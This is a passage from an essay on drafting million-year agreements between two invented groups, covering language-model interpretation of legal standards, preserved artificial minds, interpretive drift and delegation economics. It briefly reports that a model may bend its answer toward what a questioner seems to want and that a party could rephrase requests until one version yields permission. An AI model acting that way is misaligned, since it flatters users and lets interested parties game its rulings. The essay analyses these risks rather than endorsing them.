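The accident case tests whether a judge can find and apply settled law. Much of what the conduct term requires is harder than that. In an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that nobody can reduce judgement to computation when a law rests on values that people still dispute and renegotiate. They identify three kinds of case that force a judge to deal with those values directly, and all three could arise under the invented agreement:

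- *Novelty.* Engineers build a mind unlike anything the signatories considered.
- *Imprecision.* Everybody agrees that a galaxy contains ten thousand research stations, but "wild" doesn't specify how many are too many.
- *Incommensurability.* An interpreter has to weigh the lives that the Settlers could create against the wilderness that those lives would destroy.

Tying the agreement to the signatories' values at signing would remove only part of this difficulty. Fixed values can be vague, and the two groups disagreed from the start, so a machine would still have to make some choices that neither side had settled.

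*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that text that looks like a ruling, whether written by a person or a computer, needs something more to be a legitimate interpretation, and that supporters of language models have no plausible account yet of what that is. This objection is serious for a court that applies public law, because the people bound by the law never agreed to be judged by a machine. Parties to an agreement can consent to a machine interpreter, much as they can choose an arbitrator. Their consent answers the objection well for the people who sign, but less well for their remote descendants.

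### What models consider reasonable

Many standards depend on what ordinary people would consider reasonable, which has been expensive to find out. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, cites estimates of $65,000 for a US government survey and up to $60,000 for a mock trial. Lawyers and judges mostly rely on their own intuition instead.

Arbel used language models to repeat three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. Each session with a model started without any memory of the others, so he could treat thousands of sessions as if they were separate participants and assign them to different versions of a case at random. This prevented a model from adjusting its answer to one version to fit its answer to another. In nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced several human patterns that differ from what law textbooks teach:

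- In negligence cases, what other people usually do mattered more than whether a precaution was worth its cost.
- Lies about important details seemed to undermine consent less than lies about the basic nature of a transaction.
- Hidden fees in a contract seemed more enforceable than fair.

The models were better at identifying what matters to people than at judging how much it matters. Their numerical answers exaggerated some effects and understated others. A model might therefore recognize that research stations make a galaxy less wild but badly misjudge how many it would take.

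Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and AI models 25 questions about quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how many weeks late a building project may be. About half of the 500 human participants said what amount would be reasonable, and the others said what would be ideal. The researchers asked 26 models from six companies each question 20 times, which produced 13,000 answers. They told the models to give only a number, with no reasoning.

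The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to favor governments and companies, and were closest to those of people who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these results initial findings that need more systematic research. The models answered without reasoning first and were given no information about the circumstances, so the study doesn't show how they would decide after a full hearing.

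Less variation makes a machine easier to predict, but it can hide disagreement. Suppose half the signatories would have accepted ten research stations in a wild galaxy and half would have accepted a thousand. A machine that always answered "one hundred" would give the Settlers a clear limit that nobody had chosen. The bias toward governments and companies also suggests that if the Settlers left far more records than the Wardens, a machine trained on those records might favor the Settlers on every question.

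Words like "reasonable" also let the parties move the standard. An earlier survey that Patel and colleagues used found that people place a reasonable amount between the average and the ideal. Arbel's results on negligence suggest the same. If the Settlers made it normal to disturb wild galaxies a little, the average disturbance would rise, and a machine that judged as people do would gradually allow more of it.

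### When models disagree

Models can give similar answers about simple quantities but disagree completely about what someone should do. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice about whether to break a contract. In each case, one party had found a more profitable opportunity and could fully compensate the other for the loss. Some economists think breaking the contract is efficient in such cases, while many other people think having made a promise is still a reason to keep it.

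In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it in 3.9 percent of cases. The Settlers could face this question if they wanted to leave the agreement and pay the Wardens for their losses. Both models are highly predictable, so a party that knew which one would interpret the agreement could plan with confidence. But the choice of model before signing would practically decide whether the Settlers may buy their way out, even if the text never mentions it.

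Experiments on legal interpretation have also found that slight changes in a question's format can lead to very different conclusions, so an interested party such as the Settlers could keep rephrasing a request until one version produces permission. Arbel warns that a model may adjust its answer to what the questioner seems to want. Both problems threaten the main advantage of a local machine that everybody can consult.

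The signatories could reduce the problem by fixing the form of the question along with the interpreter. Each request might have to describe the plan in a standard format, and the Wardens might be able to submit their own description. The machine could then answer several versions of the question and refuse permission if its answers conflicted. Each consultation would take more work, and the process would sometimes block harmless plans.

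OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 with stronger models, so the experiments don't show how today's best models would answer, let alone those that might exist when people divide the galaxies. But they show that accuracy on settled law doesn't guarantee agreement on disputed values. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes about a contract and still give the same answer on whether people should keep their promises.

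### Preserving the signatories' intent

If the choice of interpreter matters so much, the signatories might try to preserve one that thinks as they do. *AGI and Lock-in*, a Forethought paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, explains how this might work if engineers learn to give artificial minds the goals they intend.

Written records preserve little of what people think, so nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about many new technologies. Engineers might one day copy a person's whole brain into a computer, and a million years later interpreters could question the copy about a case. If this proves impossible, an artificial mind could learn the agreement's concepts before the signing by discussing a wide range of difficult cases with the people involved. It could also store a huge amount of data about them and use it to predict what they would have thought.

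Storing such a mind without damage looks relatively easy. If a computer keeps many copies of each piece of data and repairs any that differ from the majority, the chance of a lasting error falls exponentially with the number of copies. Computers can protect calculations similarly by repeating each step on separate hardware. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps, so moving from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it. These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits the computer destroys every copy inside it, so the copies have to be in different places.

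Even a perfectly stored mind can change once it starts to learn. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if artificial minds are similar, new experiences might change what they value. So Forethought's paper suggests using a fresh copy of the original mind for each difficult or important case. The copy would learn only what it needs for the case, and the institution could reset it afterwards.

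For a case in the year 800,000, the preserved mind might need an introduction to several new sciences before it could understand the dispute, and the choice of what to teach it could influence its answer. The institution could teach several copies in different ways, with other copies advising on the teaching. All the copies would then discuss the case.

Most questions would never need such a hearing. Simpler machines, tested extensively on common situations, could handle routine requests by doing what the full process would recommend. If a routine answer costs 0.1 and one act in a thousand needs a full hearing that costs 50, the average cost is 0.15 per act, far below the standard's original cost of 2.5.

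A preserved mind would still have to represent somebody in particular. Even Francis Jackson's close allies disagreed about his wishes, and the Settlers and the Wardens start with different aims. A panel with equal numbers from each side could often tie, so the signatories would need to decide in advance what happens in a tie. Otherwise, whoever chose the panel would control the result.

### How small changes add up

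Preserved minds offer protection against interpretive drift, a gradual change in how interpreters read a term that the signatories would not have accepted. Suppose that the accepted reading of "wild" passes from one interpreter to the next once a century. This might happen when a judge retires, or when engineers train a new machine on its predecessor's rulings. A million years would contain 10,000 handovers. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of changing the reading permanently, the original reading survives them all with probability

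(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

| Chance of a lasting change at each handover | Chance that the original reading survives 10,000 handovers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

To be 99 percent confident of keeping the original reading, the signatories would need handovers that fail about once in a million times. They could hardly check this from experience, because 10,000 successful handovers in a row would be quite likely even if the true failure rate were ten times as high.

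Drift may also consist of many small shifts. If each of 10,000 handovers moves the meaning of "wild" by one unit in a random direction, many of the shifts cancel, and the meaning typically ends up about 100 units from where it began (the square root of 10,000). If every shift goes the same way, it ends up 10,000 units away. Shifts in one direction seem likely if one party always benefits from them. The Settlers would gain a little each time "wild" became easier to satisfy, and they could push for this in every dispute.

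Errors do not build up in this way if interpreters return to the preserved source for every case. If one consultation in 10,000 goes wrong, a ruling in the last century of the agreement is 99.99 percent likely to be right, the same as a ruling in the first. But an error will still spread if interpreters treat a wrong ruling as a precedent.

Majority votes can reduce random errors further. If each of 11 copies independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong in about one case in 3,400. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that all the copies misjudge the case together because they share a false belief, the majority will be wrong in about one case in a hundred, and adding a thousand more copies will make almost no difference.

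The copies are likely to share errors because they all come from one source. If the artificial mind misunderstood the Wardens before the signing, error correction will preserve the misunderstanding. Panels of different models might help, but perhaps less than one would expect from their number. Patel and colleagues point to earlier research in which different companies' models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions, possibly because they learned from overlapping text and used similar training methods. The signatories could look for shared errors before signing by comparing the mind's answers with their own in thousands of cases. After the signatories are gone, nobody will have an independent source for checking the mind's answers.

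### Keeping the questions familiar

Some disagreements between copies might reveal a deeper problem than random error. Forethought's paper gives several warning signs. The interpreters might endorse an option that less-informed versions of themselves would strongly reject, or copies with different experiences might never agree. Tools for inspecting their thoughts might show that they have begun to doubt the institution's principles.

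The institution could investigate these signs and try to correct the design, but they could also mean that the interpreters had learned something important. A preserved Warden who changed her mind about wilderness after hearing a new argument might be drifting, or she might have come to understand her own values better. The earlier instruction to correct mistakes of fact but leave values alone would apply, and interpreters would again have to decide whether her beliefs about the facts or her values had changed.

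A cautious institution could avoid the problem by keeping such arguments away from its interpreters and giving a safe but imperfect answer in any case that required them. In the extreme, it could stop all reasoning that might change anybody's values, which would halt progress in philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hope that few institutions would do this, but they say it would be more tempting if everybody who thinks hard enough about ethics eventually reaches similar conclusions. Institutions could then preserve very different values only by refusing to think about some questions.

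The institution could go further and halt technological and social change wherever it had the power, so that no situation arose in which the original values gave an unclear answer. The paper expresses the most confidence in stability for this case, describing a civilization that lasts for millions of years on Earth as especially feasible because it could simply stagnate. It expresses less confidence that a society that keeps learning could prevent drift. It describes success as more likely than not, but offers no argument that rules out every source of change.

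In a world that never changed, fixed definitions would stay accurate and intent-based clauses would keep producing familiar results, so the choice between them would matter much less. But both groups would lose every discovery they might have made. A society that stopped changing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. It would then never reach any galaxies it had already divided.

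## Combine fixed limits with room for judgement

The signatories could let interpreters adapt a term to new conditions within limits fixed in the text. This is a less drastic way to keep a clause's meaning stable than halting all change. For example, an interpreter might set the Settlers' payment at whatever percentage guarding requires, as long as it stays between 0.5 and 2 percent.

Economists study limits like these as a problem of delegation. A principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more about the case but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent to choose well, only restrict the options. Bengt Holmström set out the problem in 1977, and a simple version shows when limited discretion does better than either a fixed answer or full discretion.

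### Why a limit can beat both pure forms

Suppose the right answer to some question, such as what share of a newly formed galaxy should stay wild, is a number θ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The drafters don't know θ. The interpreter will know it, but has an upward bias of b and will answer θ + b if free to choose. The loss from a wrong answer is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1.

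If the drafters fix the answer, their best choice is 1/2. The average loss is the integral of (θ − 1/2)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If they leave the interpreter free, every answer is wrong by b, and the loss is b².

They can also let the interpreter choose any number up to a cap of 1 − b. The interpreter then answers θ + b whenever θ is below 1 − 2b, and these cases contribute (1 − 2b)b² to the average loss. When θ is higher, the interpreter answers 1 − b, the highest number available. Those values of θ run from 1 − 2b to 1, with the cap exactly in the middle, so they contribute the integral of (1 − b − θ)² over that range, which is (2/3)b³. The total is

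(1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

The best cap equals the average right answer in the cases where it binds. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the general condition that if the cap starts to bind at θ̂, the cap, θ̂ + b, must equal the average of θ above θ̂. Here that average is (1 + θ̂)/2, so θ̂ = 1 − 2b and the cap is 1 − b.

| Lean (b) | Fixed answer | Free choice | Choice up to 1 − b |
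|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a lean of 0.3, a drafter choosing between only the two pure forms would narrowly prefer the fixed answer. The cap cuts the loss by a further third. It lets the interpreter use what they know about the low cases and limits the effect of the lean in the high ones, where a free interpreter would often give answers above 1, which can never be right. At a lean of 0.5 the cap falls to 1/2, so the interpreter always chooses it and the clause becomes a fixed definition.

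Holmström proved that no other set of permitted answers does better in this setting. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) extend the analysis to a wider class of problems and find that a single range of permitted choices is still best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

### What the drafter has to know

The cap works only if the drafter knows which way the interpreter leans, because an interpreter who leans downward needs a floor instead. An interpreter who leans downward by 0.3 never wants to answer more than 0.7, so a cap of 0.7 has no effect and the loss stays at 0.09.

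In *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019), citizens write a constitution for future politicians who will know more about the world, but the citizens don't know which way those politicians will lean. If the possible lean is smaller than the uncertainty about the world, the best constitution sets both a cap and a floor. On the scale used above, if the lean could be anything up to 0.3 in either direction, the politician should be free to choose between 0.15 and 0.85. These limits reduce the average loss from 0.030 to about 0.022.

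In their model, more uncertainty about the world widens the best range, and more uncertainty about the bias narrows it. The signatories of a million-year agreement are very unsure of both, so a long life doesn't by itself favor wide or narrow limits. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet find that a similar cap and floor can be best for governments, but that a single fixed policy is better if the bias is large enough or if policy depends too much on which faction holds power. A drafter who expects different interpreters to answer the same question very differently therefore has a reason to allow them little room.

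The direction of an agent's bias may matter more than its size. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows that a single cap can work for every possible agent if the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors do far more harm than small ones. Otherwise, the principal does better to offer several sets of terms and let each agent choose among them.

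The drafters also have to know the range of possible right answers, which is harder over a million years, because a badly placed limit can do several times as much harm as the lean it was meant to control. For example, if they expect θ to lie between 0 and 1, they might cap the answer at 0.7. If conditions then change so that θ can be anything up to 2, an interpreter with a lean of 0.3 would have an average loss of 0.39 under the cap, compared with 0.09 without it. The old fixed answer of 1/2 would be worse than either, with an average loss of 0.58.

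The model has one principal with one right answer, but the agreement has two signatories. If an interpreter leans toward leaving more of a galaxy wild, the Settlers will call it an error and the Wardens may welcome it. The two groups would have to bargain over the limits, but they may still find it easier to agree on two numbers that rule out the outcomes each fears most than on a single permanent number.

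Finally, the interpreter may have to investigate to find the right answer. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out knowing no more than the principal and can learn more through effort. If the lean is small, the best set of permitted choices has both a cap and a *gap* around the answer the agent would give without investigating. An interpreter with a lean of 0.1 who did not investigate would answer 0.6, so the text might forbid answers close to 0.6. This discourages guessing, but it also rules out 0.6 when 0.6 is right. For some levels of effort, the principal prefers an agent with a slight lean to one with none, because the gap then does the principal less harm. A machine that could investigate with almost no effort would not need this encouragement.

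### Rules that yield to strong reasons

A numerical cap works for a percentage, but many terms can't be measured on a scale. For those terms, the drafter can limit judgement by specifying how strong a reason an interpreter needs to depart from the text.

In 1889 New York's highest court refused to let Elmer Palmer inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the will and the law of wills both entitled him to the property. In 1985 the US Supreme Court instead applied the literal wording of a law that required certain people to file papers before December 31. It ruled against people who filed on the 31st, although Congress had almost certainly meant to include that day.

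Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that both decisions fit one description of American law, in which judges treat a rule as a presumption. They follow it unless they have a very strong reason not to, so they accept results that are somewhat wrong, such as a harsh deadline, but reject outrageous ones.

This lets people rely on the rule in ordinary cases and still lets an interpreter prevent a disaster. It usually fails because people disagree over how strong a reason has to be to override the rule. Schauer notes that the New York decision long remained the minority view, and that many other courts let killers inherit from their victims unless a statute said otherwise.

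Postema (1991) objects in *Positivism, I Presume?* that presumptive rules are not a distinct method. A proper rule requires a judge to disregard certain reasons, whereas a presumption only adds weight to one side, which the judge must still compare with the reasons on the other. A sensible judge deciding case by case already does this, knowing that predictability and settled expectations are valuable. On this view, presumptive rules and case-by-case judgement should produce the same decisions.

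Schauer answers that a presumption in favor of a rule differs from weighing everything afresh in who sets the weight. Suppose predictability normally counts for 10 in favor of following a rule, and an interpreter has a reason worth 3 for departing from it, but nobody has relied on the rule in this case. An interpreter who weighs everything afresh gives predictability no weight and departs from the rule. Under Schauer's presumption, predictability still counts for 10 even though the reason for that weight is absent, so the interpreter follows the rule.

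Postema is probably right about an ideal judge, who would not need a weight that didn't match the facts. But a drafter may distrust an interpreter's view of when predictability matters, because that view will tend to enlarge the interpreter's power. Schauer's version is more useful for the Settlers and the Wardens. It also gives them something definite to write down, such as a list of the only reasons that can defeat a term.

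Schauer also suggests penalizing interpreters heavily for mistaken departures from the text but not for justified ones. If an interpreter gains 1 from a justified departure and loses 9 from a mistaken one, departing is worthwhile only if the interpreter has more than a 90 percent chance of being right. Postema replies that fear of punishment has nothing to do with the merits of a case and may corrupt the interpreter's judgement. The signatories could avoid that by building a machine that departs from the text only when it is 90 percent confident, but they would need good evidence that its confidence was accurate. Under either arrangement, somebody else has to decide later which departures were mistakes.

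### Whether the exception swallows the rule

Any clause that permits exceptions is open to the objection that the exceptions will undermine the rule. Schauer draws a logical version of this objection from the legal theorist Duncan Kennedy. Even if exceptions are rare, any case might be one, and the judge can find out only by considering everything that could justify an exception. Every case therefore gets the full inquiry that the rule was supposed to avoid.

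Schauer replies that an interpreter can take a quick "peek" at each case and follow the rule unless something obviously calls for an exception. Few acts would then need a full hearing. Postema says an interpreter who decides case by case could take the same shortcut. Even if that is true, Kennedy's argument still fails, because it depends on a full inquiry every time. A better criticism is that an interpreter who only peeks will miss reasons that take work to discover. If a permitted kind of power station slowly damaged a wild galaxy over 50,000 years, an interpreter peeking at the next station would see nothing exceptional.

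The other version of this problem comes from incentives and gets worse with time. If an interpreter grants 1 percent of unjustified requests and the Settlers make a thousand of them, at least one will almost certainly succeed. If that ruling counts as a precedent, one mistake can change the rule permanently.

Leaving out an exception clause doesn't necessarily prevent later governments from claiming an exception. Article 9 of Japan's constitution says that the country will never maintain land, sea or air forces. Nobody has amended it, yet Japan has a large military, which its governments justify as self-defense. Because the drafters didn't include a self-defense exception, the article doesn't specify any limits on one.

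Germany's borrowing rules show how a drafter can narrow an exception. Halac and Yared (2016) report in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* that until 2010 the government could exceed its limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could fit almost any recession. The replacement exception covered natural disasters and unusual emergencies that were outside the government's control and had a major effect on its finances. Parliament also had to approve each use, along with a plan for paying down the extra debt.

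Halac and Yared analyze when such an arrangement is best. In their model, the agent can choose anything up to a threshold or request an inspection, which reveals the right choice and makes it binding. This is the best possible rule if inspections are cheap enough, but inspecting every case is never best, however cheap inspections are. If inspections are more expensive, inspecting only a middle group of cases can be better, but this works only if the principal can commit to wasteful outcomes after an inspection. If the principal can't, the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever inspections are worth having.

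The earlier numbers show how much inspections can reduce the loss. Suppose that the Settlers choose the answer themselves and always want 0.3 more than is right. Each inspection adds 0.04 to the loss, but the Settlers bear none of that. The best threshold is then 0.2. The Settlers ask for an inspection whenever the right answer is higher than 0.2, because being held at 0.2 would leave them even further from what they want. Inspections add an average of 0.032 and the remaining errors add 0.003, for a total loss of about 0.035, compared with 0.054 under the best cap without inspections. If each inspection adds more than about 0.065, the cap without inspections gives a lower total loss.

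In this example the Settlers use the exception 80 percent of the time, but the rule still limits them because they never get more than an inspection supports. An exception could undermine the rule if a party could obtain it without proof. The model assumes that inspections are always right, so we can't rely on it for a term like "suffers", where the inspectors themselves may be wrong.

The payment term could include an exception that follows the German pattern. After a disaster that they did not cause, the Settlers could pay less for up to a hundred years if the local interpreter verified the damage. They would have to make up the difference over the next thousand payments, and the ruling would not count as a precedent. Exaggerating the damage would therefore only delay payment, which makes a false claim much less attractive.

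### Other ways to mix the two forms

An agreement can set fixed rules for the cases its drafters can describe and include a purpose clause for an interpreter to apply to the rest. For example, it could ban entering a listed galaxy or taking matter from it, and also ban any other act that disturbs the galaxy as much. Most questions would then never reach an interpreter. But a party that dislikes the fixed rules will argue that nobody foresaw its case, so the fixed rules shouldn't apply.

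The drafter can reduce that risk by letting the purpose clause either narrow or broaden the fixed limits, but not both. Schauer considers a restaurant sign that bans dogs. Letting in a guide dog narrows the rule, and using the sign to keep out bears broadens it. He observes that narrowing usually looks like the more modest use of power. In an agreement, however, the safer choice depends on which mistakes people can undo. A clause that can only add to the list of forbidden disturbances might keep the Settlers away from a star unnecessarily, but it could never let them burn one.

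The opposite mixture is a standard with a list of safe cases. The agreement might require the Wardens' galaxies to stay wild and add that up to ten research stations in each are always acceptable. People who stay within the list need no advice, and those with unusual plans can still ask for a ruling. But every galaxy may soon have ten stations, whether or not anyone needs them. Interpreters may also start to treat ten as the maximum, much as officials treated the $4 in the Robinson treaties. The agreement should therefore state that going beyond the list is not presumed to be a breach.

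Scheduled redefinition replaces a definition on a fixed date while keeping its practical effect the same on that day. When metrologists redefined the kilogram, they chose a value for the Planck constant that matched the old cylinder as closely as they could measure, so shops and factories didn't have to change anything. This method lets the parties base a definition on something better without either side gaining from the switch, but it also carries over any error in the old definition.

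Small mismatches can also accumulate. If each new definition may differ from the last by 1 percent and the parties adopt one every 10,000 years, a hundred changes in the same direction multiply the original quantity by 2.7 over a million years, even though each change is within the limit. The agreement should therefore require each version to stay close to the first one as well as to its predecessor.

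Rulings that bind later interpreters make a standard more predictable each time somebody uses it, but they also preserve mistakes. Suppose that an interpreter has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a yes-or-no question that will arise a thousand times. If each ruling is independent, about a hundred will be wrong. If the first ruling binds the rest, the expected number of errors is the same, but there is a 10 percent chance that all thousand rulings will be wrong. The signatories could reduce this risk by requiring three interpreters to reach the same ruling separately before it becomes binding. If their errors are independent, there is a one in a thousand chance that all three will agree on the wrong answer, and a 27 percent chance that they will disagree and leave the question open.

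Last, a clause needs a fallback in case it stops making sense, which many LIBOR contracts lacked. But if the Settlers would owe less under the fallback, they have a reason to make the original clause fail, perhaps by losing the records it depends on. A drafter can discourage this by making the fallback slightly worse than the original for whichever side is better able to cause the failure. If both sides could cause it, a compromise between their interests won't deter either of them, and the text may need a penalty for whichever side causes the failure.

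### A form for each term

The right mix of fixed limits and judgement depends on how often a question arises, how long a definition will stay accurate, who can see a breach, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. The three terms of the invented agreement differ on all four.

| | Territory | Payment | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Whenever a ship or machine approaches a listed galaxy | A million times, once a year | Once for each new design of mind |
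| Expected life of a definition | Probably most of a million years | The whole agreement for the length of a year, perhaps centuries for the percentage | Unknown, and possibly only decades |
| Visibility of a breach | Guards see it at once, others up to millions of years later | The Wardens notice a missed payment within a year, but false totals may take far longer | Perhaps nobody outside the computer sees it |
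| Reversibility | Nobody can restore a star after using it up | The Settlers can pay arrears | Nobody can undo suffering |
| Chosen form | Fixed definition with a one-way purpose clause | Fixed formula that an interpreter resets on schedule, within limits | Intent-based clause with fixed prohibitions and prior approval |
| Draft text | "Without the owner's consent, nobody may enter a galaxy group in Schedule A, take matter or energy from it, or disturb it from outside as much as either act would." | "Every 31,557,600 seconds the Settlers deliver energy equal to 1 percent of the heat leaving their regions; after every 10,000 payments the local interpreter resets this percentage, between 0.5 and 2, to match the cost of guarding." | "Neither group may create a mind that suffers, in the sense that Schedule C illustrates, or run a new design before the interpreter approves it; the interpreter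 may never approve a kind that Schedule C forbids." |

#### Territory

The territory term comes closest to a pure rule. A rule suits it because the question will arise far more often than the 400 times at which a rule broke even in the worked example, the list should age slowly, and the worst mistakes are permanent. Interpreters cannot grant exceptions, since one wrong decision could leave a galaxy without its stars. The term will sometimes keep the Settlers out when entering would do no harm, but they can then ask the owner for permission.

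This choice assumes that keeping others out of a galaxy is enough to keep it wild. If the main threats came from outside, such as machines that could alter a galaxy's stars from a distance, the list of galaxies would protect very little. Protection would then depend mostly on the words about outside disturbance, so the term would in practice be a standard.

#### Payment

The payment term combines a formula that needs no interpretation in an ordinary year with a review on a known date. The Robinson treaties set no review date, which made it easy for the Crown to leave the annuity at $4 after raising it in 1875. If each review cost 1,000, the hundred reviews in a million years would add 0.1 to the cost of each payment, compared with the extra 2.5 per act that a fully open standard cost in the worked example. The limits also restrict drift, because even a hundred reviews all decided in favor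 of the same side could not push the percentage below 0.5 or above 2. Each region needs its own interpreter, since a new percentage set in the Milky Way would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda.

This arrangement assumes that the right percentage will stay near that range. If guarding could someday need a hundred times as much energy, a ceiling of 2 percent would ruin the Wardens, and an intent-based clause with inspections of how much energy guarding actually takes would be better. Conversely, the delegation model implies that a single fixed percentage would do at least as well if the interpreter's lean were known to be at least half as large as the whole range of plausible percentages.

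#### Conduct

The conduct term needs the most judgement, because nobody can list the minds that engineers might build in a million years. It also has the strictest procedure, which requires designs to be approved in advance. Outsiders would struggle to prove that a program suffers, but an inspector can check fairly easily whether it matches an approved design. The Wardens can therefore prove a breach without settling whether the program suffers. The fixed prohibitions protect the kinds of mind that both groups were already sure about, even if later interpreters forget what "suffers" meant.

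When the Settlers' designs have to wait for approval, flourishing lives begin later, which is a real loss by the Settlers' moral view. A deadline would help, but the draft shouldn't treat silence as approval, because a mistaken refusal can be reversed for the next mind, while a mistaken approval may already have caused suffering on an enormous scale.

This choice makes sense only if interpreters would judge unfamiliar minds better than an old list would. If the signatories expected one side to gain control of the interpreters, or found before signing that every available machine misunderstood suffering in the same way, a fixed list of permitted designs would be safer. Such a list would also be enough if the Settlers planned to use only a few dozen designs for the whole million years and both groups could examine them all before signing.
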